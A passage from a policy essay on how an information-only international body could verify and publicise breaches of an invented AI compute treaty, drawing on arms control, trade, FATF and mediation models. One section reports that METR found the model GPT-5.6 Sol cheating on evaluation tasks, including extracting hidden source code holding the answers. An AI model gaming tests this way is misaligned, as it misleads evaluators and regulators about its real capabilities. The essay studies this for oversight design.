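None of this covers a data centre that B never declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many modest sites can together do the work of a large one. Suppose shipping records show that B received 130,000 chips, but inspectors can find only 100,000. The missing 30,000 could complete a run at the cap in a little over three months. B might instead have scrapped them, resold them or left them in a warehouse. The records cannot show what happened, but inspectors can ask B to account for the missing chips.

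People can report activity that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six "layers" of verification, and these are the ones that governments could use soonest. An engineer at B's data centre would know whether there had been a training run, but whether inspectors hear from that engineer depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are.

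Past agreements give some reason to take human sources seriously. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspections. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then established the violation. The inspectors knew from the tip where to look, and their findings carried more weight than an accusation from the government's enemies could have.

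States' own satellites are less help with AI than they were with missiles, because they can photograph a missile silo or a cooling tower but can't show what a computer is calculating. Under the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, but both also relied on inspections. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but it became harder to confirm that they did.

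Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research on them is much further along. Scher and Thiergart are a little more hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. On either view, a new information body would depend at first on inspectors, informants and B's cooperation, and would have to state its margins of error openly.

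### The nuclear test ban as a model

The purest example of an international body that only takes measurements is the Vienna organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans. Others detect very low-frequency sound in the air or collect radioactive particles and gases.

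The stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna. Computers and then human analysts combine them to work out where and when an event happened and how large it was. Member states can have both the raw data and the resulting bulletins, and under the treaty's protocol they make the final judgement about what an event was. When the network picked up North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, the organisation reported what its stations had recorded, and governments concluded that these were nuclear tests and decided on sanctions.

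This works well for a large explosion because there is little to interpret. When a strong shock at a known test site is followed by a government's announcement that it has tested a bomb, members don't need a tribunal to decide what happened. All members also receive the data at the same time, so a small state doesn't have to rely on what a large one chooses to share.

In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing a "zero-yield" standard, meaning no nuclear explosion however small, and Russia denied it. The two governments could disagree about both the facts and the rule, because the monitoring network cannot reliably detect the smallest explosions and the test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The data centre in Vienna also uses judgement in its routine work, when it applies agreed criteria to screen out events that look like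 earthquakes or mining blasts.

The treaty would be a less pure example of supplying information if it were in full operation. It has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. If it did enter into force, members could request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 states on an executive council would have to approve. The council would then consider whether a violation had occurred. So the founders did not think measurements alone would be enough for every case, even with a rule this simple.

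The bigger difficulty in copying the network for AI is that training a model sends no shock wave across a border. Test ban stations can detect an explosion in a country that has never signed the treaty, but almost everything worth knowing about B's training run is inside B's building, and installing a meter there requires B's permission. A full record of the traffic between B's chips might also reveal many trade secrets, whereas seismic readings reveal very few. AI companies and their governments may therefore be most resistant to the best feature of the Vienna system, which is that it sends the same raw data to every member.

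### Why states keep evidence to themselves

Even if A knows exactly what B did, it may keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. A state that reveals a violation gains if others then put pressure on the violator, but loses if the violator or anyone else learns something useful from the revelation and changes its behaviour. Carnegie and Carson call these losses "adaptation costs".

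Suppose A's evidence comes from an engineer inside B's data centre. If A published it, A would gain 5 from a united response to B but lose 8 because B would find the engineer, so A stays silent. Now suppose A can show the evidence privately to a neutral body. The body's word persuades other governments nearly as well, so A would gain 4, and there is a one-in-four chance that the body's files leak and B finds the engineer. A's expected loss falls to 2, so it shares the evidence. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a body that can keep a secret might learn more than one that publishes everything it receives. Carnegie and Carson compare the first kind of body to a bank vault and the second to a conveyor belt.

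Carnegie and Carson think it is a poor solution for A to publish its conclusion without the details. That seems right for the compute treaty, because State C would want to see the details that distinguish A's evidence from an ordinary accusation against a rival.

An innocent state can face the same dilemma. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, the Canadian government withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it. B may do the same if the logs that would prove its innocence also show how its best company trains models. Other states would then be unable to tell its refusal from that of a guilty state.

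Carnegie and Carson support their argument partly with historical cases. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they withheld what they knew. In the 1990s Washington helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, yet refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities, and the lead prosecutor complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, by contrast, the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles and won a great deal of support, but an internal assessment the following year concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

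These cases show that the dilemma is real, but not how often it arises or whether a confidential body solves it. The American memoranda from 1963 are particularly good evidence because officials wrote them for each other rather than for the public. Carnegie and Carson address the remaining questions using statistics, interviews and archives on nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment. They conclude that organisations able to protect secrets prompt more disclosures. In the nuclear part of this work, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, they found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The second result is harder to interpret because the agency also gained other powers in the 1990s.

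A body that relies on states for intelligence lets them choose which violations to report. A state with good intelligence might hand over everything it has on B and nothing on its own ally. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this gives informed states subtle influence over the organisation. A compute treaty would be especially vulnerable, because few governments have the spies and technical staff to detect a hidden training run. The body would need its own inspectors, who can visit sites that no state has reported. Keeping the intelligence secret also conflicts with letting every member judge the evidence for itself.

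Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about company secrets in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information cannot create well-founded trust in the leading AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors deep access under strict protection and having them publish their conclusions but not the underlying material. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest, and auditors could not rule out serious deception by the company below the highest. Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An inspector who suspects a government of hiding a training run needs the highest level.

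### The rules inside a measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated at the software tasks it was given, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same set-up, and the measured time horizon depended on how the testers handled the cheating.

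| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, which favours counting the attempt as a failure. But breaking into a hidden file also takes skill, and for some purposes it is the skill that governments are worried about. Discarding such attempts avoids the argument, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

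Suppose the invented treaty also required inspections for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Such a rule is plausible, since the leaders who signed the September call wanted governments to convene once models pass capability thresholds. Whether Sol had to be inspected would then depend on how cheating is scored. Sol would be well under the limit if cheating counts as failure and over it on either of the other treatments.

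The drafters could fix the scoring method in advance, as METR had done. This would stop the testers from choosing a method to suit a government, but it would not make the result accurate. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement, including the one from its standard method. It judged from the long-term trend and other test results, which OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A fixed rule could have forced METR to report 11.3 hours as a conclusive result.

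METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty inspector could reasonably let B check a report for trade secrets, but B should not be able to block the finding.

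Counting operations also needs rules, even though it looks more solid than measuring ability. *How to Catch a GPU* lists several possible units for a threshold, including total operations, operations per second and "total processing performance", a measure of chips that also accounts for the number of bits each operation handles. Suppose B's run used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on 8-bit numbers. A plain count puts B over the cap, but if the treaty weights operations by their number of bits, with 16 bits as the standard, the same run comes to $0.6 \times 10^{26}$ and B is well within it.

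The inspectors also need a rule about which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards for later research, so inspectors who used the same scope would record nothing for computation done on consumer cards. The treaty's members can specify a unit and a list of chips, but if a new number format or processor appears between meetings, the inspectors will have to choose a figure for it until the members next meet.

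## Publishing violations so that other states can respond

Once inspectors have a figure for B's training run, the treaty's members have to decide whether the inspectors report it only to the government that complained or to every member. The best argument that information can replace enforcement assumes that every member is told. If a state that cheats one partner loses the cooperation of all the others, it may be better off keeping its promises even though no court can force it to. Economists have worked this out in detail for medieval merchants and for trading nations.

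### Merchant judges without police

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant parts of Europe met at fairs in Champagne, now in north-eastern France. They often traded on promises, such as a promise to deliver more goods of the same quality as a sample. A seller who delivered something worse could be gone before the buyer noticed. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how judges with almost no power over merchants from far away could have kept them honest.

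In their model, each merchant earns 1 from a deal if both are honest. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Two merchants who deal with each other for years may stay honest to keep each other's business. Milgrom and colleagues show that honesty can also survive among merchants who never meet twice, if each one knows how his next partner behaved last time and can punish him if he cheated someone else. Without that knowledge, nothing a merchant does today affects how strangers treat him tomorrow, so everybody cheats at every opportunity.

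A judge can restore honest trade without telling everyone everything:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. If both records are clean, they trade.
3. A victim of cheating can appeal, at some cost, but only if he checked the record first. This gives merchants a selfish reason to check.
4. The judge works out who cheated and awards damages.
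5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge records it, and nobody will deal honestly with him until he pays.

Suppose an honest deal earns a merchant 1, cheating an honest partner earns him 3, checking the record costs 0.2, and he values the next deal at 0.8 of the present one. A clean record is then worth $0.8 \times 0.8/(1-0.8) = 3.2$ to him. Damages below 2 would not deter cheating, because he could pay them out of the extra profit. If damages were above 3.2, he would rather give up trading than pay, and his victim, expecting no payment, would not appeal. So a judge without police can deter cheating only by setting damages between 2 and 3.2.

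The judge in this model rules on disputes but cannot enforce his rulings, so the other merchants do all the punishing. He records unpaid judgments rather than complaints, because outsiders cannot tell whether a complaint is true. If he published every complaint without ruling on it, an honest trader falsely accused by a rival would look the same as a cheat.

The judge might also threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against a merchant unless the merchant bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues find that merchants can defeat this threat if they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay again. They then refuse to pay and stay away, so the judge loses his fees. Bribes from guilty merchants who want their records hidden seem harder to stop. A treaty body would face much the same problem if a powerful state pressed to be left off its list of violators.

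The account is doubtful as history. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs' authorities controlled who could enter and would jail a merchant they caught cheating. The model's logic does not depend on the Champagne fairs, but without them it loses its most famous example of trade that flourished without coercion.

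### Bilateral and multilateral punishment

The WTO cannot force a member to do anything either. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, asked what such an institution could add to a set of bilateral deals. He compared a case where only the victim knows about a violation with one where an institution tells every government. The victim knows in both cases, so publicity can help only by letting third countries punish the violator too.

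In his model, three countries repeatedly set import tariffs. A tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because it pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, but it harms the exporting country more. All three would therefore be better off with free trade than with a general trade war. Arranged in a circle, each country is a net importer from the neighbour on its right and a net exporter to the neighbour on its left. The net importer in each pair is more powerful, in the sense that it would lose less from a trade war between the two, or even gain. Each country is therefore more powerful than the neighbour on its right and less powerful than the one on its left.

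Under bilateral punishment, a violation leads to a permanent trade war between the violator and its victim. Under multilateral punishment, the violator faces a permanent trade war with both neighbours. Maggi's Proposition 1 compares the best agreement that each threat can sustain:

- If power is unequal within the pairs, multilateral punishment makes the countries better off than bilateral punishment does.
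- Under bilateral punishment the weaker partner in each pair has to cut its tariff further from the trade-war level. Under multilateral punishment the stronger partner does.
- If power is equal within the pairs, the two threats work equally well.

The clearest case is a perfect triangle in which X buys only from Y, Y buys only from Z, and Z buys only from X. If X puts a tariff on Y's goods, Y cannot retaliate, because it buys nothing from X. Say that the tariff gains X 3 a year, and that access to Z's market is worth 5 a year to X. If only Y may punish, X gains 3 every year and loses nothing, so no value of $\delta$, the weight it gives to next year, will deter it. If Z closes its market from the following year on, X is deterred when

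$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \le \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when } 3 \le 5\delta, \text{ or } \delta \ge 0.6.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, X gains 30 from cheating over time and loses 45. With $\delta = 0.5$, it gains 6 and loses 5, so it cheats even though everybody will find out.

Y could instead pay X not to cheat, but the payment must also be self-enforcing. It must be large enough for X to prefer it to cheating, and small enough for Y to prefer paying to keeping the money and losing the market. In this example, those conditions become $3 \le 5\delta^2$, so payments work only if $\delta$ is at least about 0.77. With $\delta = 0.8$, Y would have to pay between 3.75 and 4 a year, most of what the open market is worth to it. Maggi concludes that payments reduce the problem of unequal power but cannot fully replace punishment by third countries.

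The advantage of multilateral punishment disappears when power is equal because a would-be cheat adapts to it. Suppose a country gains 3 once by cheating a partner and then loses 2 in each later year because that partner retaliates. If a second partner also retaliates, the yearly loss doubles to 4. But a country that expects both to retaliate may as well cheat both, which doubles the gain to 6. The ratio of gain to loss is unchanged, so deterring the country still requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.6.

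### How much third countries should punish

In the triangle with $\delta = 0.9$, Z only needs to take away 3.4 of the 5 a year, and taking more would add no deterrence. Maggi finds something similar in the general model. Sanctions by third countries only have to stop a strong state from singling out a weak partner. They cannot help against a state that cheats everyone at once, because every country is then a victim and punishes on its own account. They are unnecessary when a weak state cheats a strong one, since the strong one can retaliate by itself. The more countries join the sanctions, the smaller each one's share of the punishment can be.

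Maggi concludes that third countries should threaten only the mildest sanctions that work. He assumes that governments occasionally see a violation where there was none, and that a third country loses slightly more by punishing than the victim does. Some punishments will then begin by mistake even if everyone complies, and every unnecessary year of them is a waste. By this reasoning, a compute treaty should not make every member cut off all chip sales as soon as an inspector reports a number over the cap, even if A would like it to.

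### Refusing the investigation

B may keep the inspectors out. Maggi allows for this by letting any government freely block information. He finds that the countries can still sustain the same agreement, as long as the institution can announce the refusal and all the partners punish it. B then gains nothing by hiding a breach, because it faces the full punishment anyway.

This depends on two conditions, and a compute treaty might meet neither. First, other states must be able to see the refusal. They would see B lock a gate, but they might not know that B had deleted a log. Maggi's example is a government that withholds some of its documents undetected. Second, a state must have nothing to gain from refusing except hiding a breach. An innocent B might still refuse if revealing its secrets would harm it more than the sanctions would, and the other states would then punish a state that had committed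 no breach.

### The judgement inside the announcement

The institution in Maggi's paper verifies violations as well as publicising them, and he assumes that it does so "automatically, honestly, and without delay". To verify a violation, it must first interpret and apply the agreement. The paper therefore does not show that an information-only body can do a court's work.

Anyone can look up a tariff, but a third country often cannot tell whether it was legal. For example, trade rules allow extra protection when an unexpected surge of imports threatens to injure a domestic industry, and a distant government may not know whether that has happened. An institution that reports only that X raised its tariff to 20% leaves each member to judge whether the increase was legal, whereas in Maggi's model the members receive that judgment.

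Maggi's historical evidence also involves adjudication. He lists eight disputes between 1949 and 1995 in which a strong member of the world trade system gave way to one or more weaker ones. After Brazil complained in 1961 about higher British tariffs on bananas, Britain lost the case and agreed to comply. In 1980 the United States agreed to withdraw a duty that India had challenged, before a panel had formed. Maggi suggests the strong states feared for their reputation with the whole membership.

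That is plausible, but he chose cases in which the strong side complied, so they do not show how often strong states comply. He accepts that how to interpret the cases is debatable. He also found no case of members openly imposing sanctions together (WTO rules let only the injured member retaliate). If third countries exerted pressure, they did so more quietly, perhaps by being less cooperative in later negotiations. The cases also cannot show that publicity would have worked without a ruling, because most of the strong states backed down after a panel had ruled or when a panel was expected.

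For a compute treaty, this matters most when the members interpret the rule differently, as they might with generated data. If they receive only the figures, they will not make the common response that Maggi's model requires.

### What carries over to AI

Maggi wrote about tariffs, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from his model rather than a finding. Judging from the model, publicity would be much more useful in some situations than in others.

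In the first case, A and B are the only leading AI powers, and each could seriously harm the other. Publishing B's breach to a dozen smaller states would add little, because A can already punish B and the smaller states have few penalties to add. Inspectors could still be very valuable to A, because it may not be able to tell what B's data centre has been doing, whereas the victim in Maggi's model always notices a violation. A and B therefore have good reason to want reliable inspections of each other, but less reason to share the results with other states.

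Publicity matters more when the state that feels threatened is weak. State C might discover that B has broken the cap but be unable to respond effectively, because B needs nothing from C. C is then in Y's position in the triangle. It needs other states to respond, and at least one of them must control something that B wants.

Chips are the obvious candidate. According to Barnett, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the advanced memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. A state that hosts one of these firms could act as Z even against a much larger country. If there are several such states, they would have to act together. Maggi notes that a country under embargo in one market can sell more in another, so two embargoes at once hurt more than twice as much as one. The same should be true of a buyer that can switch between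 chip suppliers.

But a chip supplier's threat would be less believable than Z's in the trade model. Z gains from putting a tariff on X's goods, whereas a government that stops its companies from selling chips to B gives up revenue for as long as the embargo lasts, and it may look for reasons to doubt the inspectors' report. An embargo also leaves B with the chips it already has, and Barnett expects that states might stockpile chips if they see restrictions coming.

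The strongest states have their own reasons not to respond to violations. In an extension of Maggi's model, one country leads for a time and is then replaced by another. The leader enforces the rules for weaker countries because it may be weak itself one day. If the lead rarely changes hands, this arrangement is worth much less. A government that expects its lead in AI to be permanent would have little reason to spend anything on protecting C.

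More seriously, these models assume that the same states will keep playing the same game. After X cheats and Z retaliates, X still wants to export to Z. A forbidden AI model could change the game. Barnett argues that once a state has trained a model, it may be infeasible to prove to others that every copy is gone. Training a leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. B could therefore accept its punishment and keep the model.

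The model might also make B less dependent on the states punishing it. Suppose B's yearly loss when they stop cooperating falls from 5 to 2, while its gain from the breach stays at 3. Deterrence would then require $3 \le 2\delta$, which is impossible because $\delta$ is below 1. The other states might foresee this and decide that punishing B is no longer worthwhile.

The timing of publication makes a large difference. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips finish a run at the cap in about a month. If the body publishes the breach a year later, the members will learn of it too late to prevent it. If it warns them in the second week, they may still be able to press B to stop, but the body will have weaker evidence and a greater risk of being wrong.

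### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

Governments already use public lists in this way against money laundering. The G7 countries and others created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, evaluates countries against them and names those with serious weaknesses. The FATF puts countries that are not cooperating on its black list and calls on other states to take extra precautions and countermeasures against them. In February 2021, the black list contained only Iran and North Korea, and the grey list contained 19 countries that had agreed to fix their weaknesses under monitoring.

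The grey list is the better test of publicity because it does not formally restrict transactions. Any harm comes from how banks and investors react. For example, a bank may drop its customers in a listed country because checking them has become too expensive.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the grey list, based on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, but it tries to separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks can learn during the long evaluation. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of listing. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks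 are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. If an AI list worked the same way, removing an innocent state from it would not repair all the damage.

Other studies have found less effect from listing. Kida and Paetzold report that Kudrle studied 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect. They also report that Collin, Cook and Soramaki examined payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but showed no consistent change in the payments they sent. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) challenges the usual story that listing frightens investors away, and reruns models used to support it. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, later work by Case-Ruchala and Nance shows that the estimates change with the countries in the sample and the definition of a listing.

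One difficulty is that countries are listed because their controls are weak, and weak controls could deter investors even without a list. Lagarda and Verastegui deal with this better than the earlier studies that used yearly data, because they look for a sudden change at the moment of publication. A real but moderate effect therefore seems more likely than none. But this effect is on flows of money, and they say explicitly that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. A government designing a compute treaty would care most about the equivalent question, whether publishing violations reduces them.

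FATF also does more than supply information. It writes the standards, judges whether a country meets them and decides which list the country belongs on. Like the merchant judge, it reaches a verdict and leaves the punishment to others. If the larger estimates are right, a verdict can hurt a country even when the body that issues it has no power to enforce it, but we can infer little from them about what would happen if FATF published only its raw evidence.

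The countries that listing hurts most may not be the ones where collective pressure is most needed. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those more open to trade and foreign capital. Afronomicslaw, a website on economic law and Africa, complains that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan have never been listed, although it counts them among the main suppliers of financial secrecy. Japan and Luxembourg were among FATF's founding members. A country can be secretive and still meet the standards, so their absence from the lists does not prove favouritism. But in Maggi's model, third countries need to act when strong countries break the rules against weak ones, while FATF's lists seem to have most force against countries that could do little to resist anyway.

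### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar structure for AI. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or models, and states without a certificate would lose trade. The proposal suggests a threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which is a hundredth of the cap in the invented treaty. Other proposals suggest thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$.

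Unlike FATF, which treats a country as in good standing until it names that country on a list, a certifying body would require each country to earn its standing first. If B kept inspectors out, the body could withhold or withdraw B's certificate, and B would face the consequences without anyone having to accuse it of a forbidden run or prove one. This would make it much harder for B to benefit from blocking an investigation, but a state that refused inspection to protect innocent secrets would face the same consequences.

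The body would still be passing judgement each time it granted or refused a certificate, and its tools for doing so would be immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function" by giving confident assurance that a system is safe. Certifying a country rather than a model partly avoids this problem, because it is easier to check whether national regulators have the staff and legal powers to do their job than whether a model is safe. But a country with an excellent regulator could still run a secret military project.

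An all-or-nothing certificate also makes it hard to match the penalty to the violation. A state that filed its reports late could lose as much trade as one that had hidden a data centre, a much harsher penalty than the mild sanctions Maggi recommends. The body could issue provisional certificates or warnings, as FATF in effect does with its two lists, but each extra grade would give governments another decision to lobby over.

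How much a refusal would hurt depends on what trade the state would lose and who would have to stop trading with it. A small country that exports software might be unable to bear losing its foreign customers, and a country that imports all its chips would be vulnerable to losing that supply. But the United States and China together have most of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. If both declined to seek a certificate, the certified states would have to cut themselves off from the two largest AI economies to enforce the penalty, and few would be likely to do so.

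## Mediating between states as an honest broker

Publishing B's breach achieves little if the states that could punish B would rather keep trading with it. If A and B are the two leading AI powers, the compute treaty may survive only on terms that both accept voluntarily. A mediator can help them find those terms without having power over either.

Suppose state A wants inspectors in all of state B's data centres, and B offers access to one. If the talks fail, the treaty collapses, A stops selling chips to B, and both race to train larger models. Each knows things about its own prospects in that race that the other doesn't. B may have a large hidden stock of chips, or its reserves may be much smaller than A fears. If B admits that its reserves are small, A will demand more, so B has good reason to bluff, and A to doubt what B says.

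A mediator can meet each government alone and withhold part of what it hears. It can then propose terms that account for both governments' secrets without revealing them. A body that published everything it learned could not do this, because B would never tell it about the reserves.

### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) sets out a model in which a mediator who can only suggest a decision prevents exactly as much conflict as an arbitrator who can enforce one.

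Two sides dispute something worth 1, which here could be the benefits of the compute treaty. If they fail to agree, conflict shrinks its value to $\theta$. Each side is strong with probability $q$ and weak otherwise, and it knows only its own type. In a conflict, two sides of the same type each get half of what is left, and a strong side facing a weak one gets a share $p$ of it.

Take $p = 0.9$, $\theta = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$. A strong side gets $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ from fighting a weak one, which is left with 0.07. Two strong sides that fight get 0.35 each. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent therefore expects

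$$0.6 \times 0.63 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.518$$

from conflict, and it refuses an equal split worth 0.5. If the opponent turns out to be strong too, this is an expensive mistake.

The arbitrator and the mediator both hear each side in private, but either side can reject the mediator's proposal. These are their best plans under the paper's formulas:

| What the sides report | Arbitrator's decision | Mediator's proposal |
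|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Usually an equal split; at least 5.7% of the time, 0.63 to one side |
| One strong, one weak | 0.572 to the strong side | 0.63 to the strong side (55.1%) or an equal split (44.9%) |
| Both strong | Equal split (58.3%) or none (41.7%) | Equal split (58.3%) or none (41.7%) |

The sides fight if the third party offers nothing, which happens only when both are strong. The chance of conflict is therefore $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.417$, or about 6.7%, whether the third party is an arbitrator or a mediator.

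Abandoning two strong sides, even though both would have taken an equal split, removes a weak side's incentive to lie about its strength. If the third party always found a settlement, a weak side could expect 0.543 from claiming to be strong and only 0.471 from telling the truth. The risk of a fight with a truly strong opponent lowers the expected value of lying to 0.471, the same as telling the truth.

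If the arbitrator's figure of 0.572 were only a suggestion, a strong side that received it would realise that its opponent was weak and reject it, because fighting would bring 0.63. The mediator avoids this by sometimes proposing 0.63 and sometimes an equal split. A strong side that receives an equal offer cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. After an equal offer, the opponent is weak with probability 53.6%, so fighting would bring $0.536 \times 0.63 + 0.464 \times 0.35 = 0.5$, no more than the offer. Averaged over both offers, a strong side facing a weak one gets 0.572, the same as from the arbitrator.

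The mediator occasionally proposes an unequal split between two weak sides because a strong side could otherwise gain by pretending to be weak. It could treat an equal offer as a sign that its opponent was probably weak too, and then fight, which would earn it 0.522 on average instead of 0.518.

The two sides could also talk without a mediator. Hörner and colleagues model this as a peace conference at which both announce their strength at once, and which then produces a proposal or breaks down. The mediator's advantage over such talks depends on how destructive conflict is:

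| Arrangement | Chance of conflict if it destroys 30% of the value | Chance if it destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| Mediator | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| Best truthful direct talks | 12.1% | 38.3% |
| No communication | 40% | 40% |

When conflict destroys 30%, the mediator roughly halves the risk that remains after direct talks. When it destroys only 20%, a strong side can get 0.72 by fighting a weak one, so the mediator has to offer it that much every time. The strong side then learns exactly what it would have learned in direct talks, and the mediator adds nothing. So a mediator would be most useful to A and B if both governments believed an AI race would be very destructive. If one of them thinks it would win the race and lose little, even an arbitrator with enforcement power would often fail.

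The arbitrator in this comparison is weaker than a national court because it cannot summon anyone. A court that could compel both sides to attend and enforce its judgment would order an equal split every time, and there would be no conflict. Few governments would give a court that power over their AI programmes. A tribunal that issues public rulings nobody enforces is more realistic, but in this model it would lack both the arbitrator's power and the mediator's secrecy.

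### Secrecy, walking away and the kind of secret

The mediator must meet the sides separately and keep what they say confidential. If both sides report honestly but a strong side then bribes someone in the mediator's office and learns that its opponent is weak, it will reject the equal split. Strong-against-weak disputes that would have ended in an equal split make up about 22% of all cases, so if every strong side had such a source, the chance of conflict would rise from 6.7% to about 28%, more than twice the risk in direct talks. Leaks would be a serious concern for a compute treaty's mediator, because two capable intelligence services would badly want the secrets it held.

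The mediator must also be willing to walk away. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to giving up in some cases does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator without this commitment does worse still, because the sides would not agree to take part. Real mediators may find the commitment hard to keep. A foreign minister who has spent a month flying between two capitals will want an agreement, and will be most tempted to continue when two strong sides are both ready to accept one.

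The mediator's departure must also harm A and B, and the model assumes that it leads to conflict. If the two sides could resume talking instead, a weak side would have much less to fear from bluffing.

Finally, the advantage of mediation depends on what the sides are hiding. In this model each side hides its strength, which affects what the opponent would get from a conflict. Fey and Ramsay studied a similar model in which each side hides how much a war would hurt it, and found that shuttle diplomacy (a mediator travelling between the sides) had no advantage over direct talks. B's hidden chips are a secret about strength, because they would change A's chances in a race as well as B's. The political trouble an embargo would cause A's president is the kind of secret Fey and Ramsay studied. A real dispute over compute would involve both kinds, so the benefit of mediation is probably smaller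 than the worked case suggests.

Governments often use mediators. Hörner and colleagues cite a database in which 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001 had a mediator, as did 46% of those from 1990 onward. These figures do not show that the mediators prevented any wars.

### The laboratory test

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model with human subjects. Pairs of subjects, each either strong or weak, negotiated over how to share a resource, and each knew only their own strength. If they failed to agree, the resource shrank and the outcome depended on their strengths. A strong subject facing a weak one took everything that remained, which corresponds to $p = 1$.

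In the direct treatment, the two subjects sent each other one message about their strength, which could be false or blank. Each then either walked out or demanded a small share, half, or a large share. In the mediation treatment, they sent their messages to a computer, which followed the theoretically best plan and either proposed a split or refused to mediate. The subjects knew the plan in advance. Another treatment replaced the computer with a third subject, who could not commit to walking away.

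The subjects were significantly more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts. In particular, weak subjects were more willing to admit that they were weak. But the pairs did not reach peaceful settlements more often with the computer mediating, which is striking because the experiment's design favored mediation. The computer could not abandon its procedure or leak information, and direct talks lacked the shared random device that the theory allows them.

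This is partly because the same mediation plan is compatible with many patterns of behaviour, most of which lead to more conflict than the best one. It is also because withholding information works only if every side is honest. In the worked case, a strong side that receives an equal offer is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If just 5% of weak sides falsely claim to be strong, a strong side with an equal offer is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and its payoff from fighting rises from 0.5 to 0.501. If every strong side acted on that small gain, the chance of conflict would jump from about 7% to about 39%.

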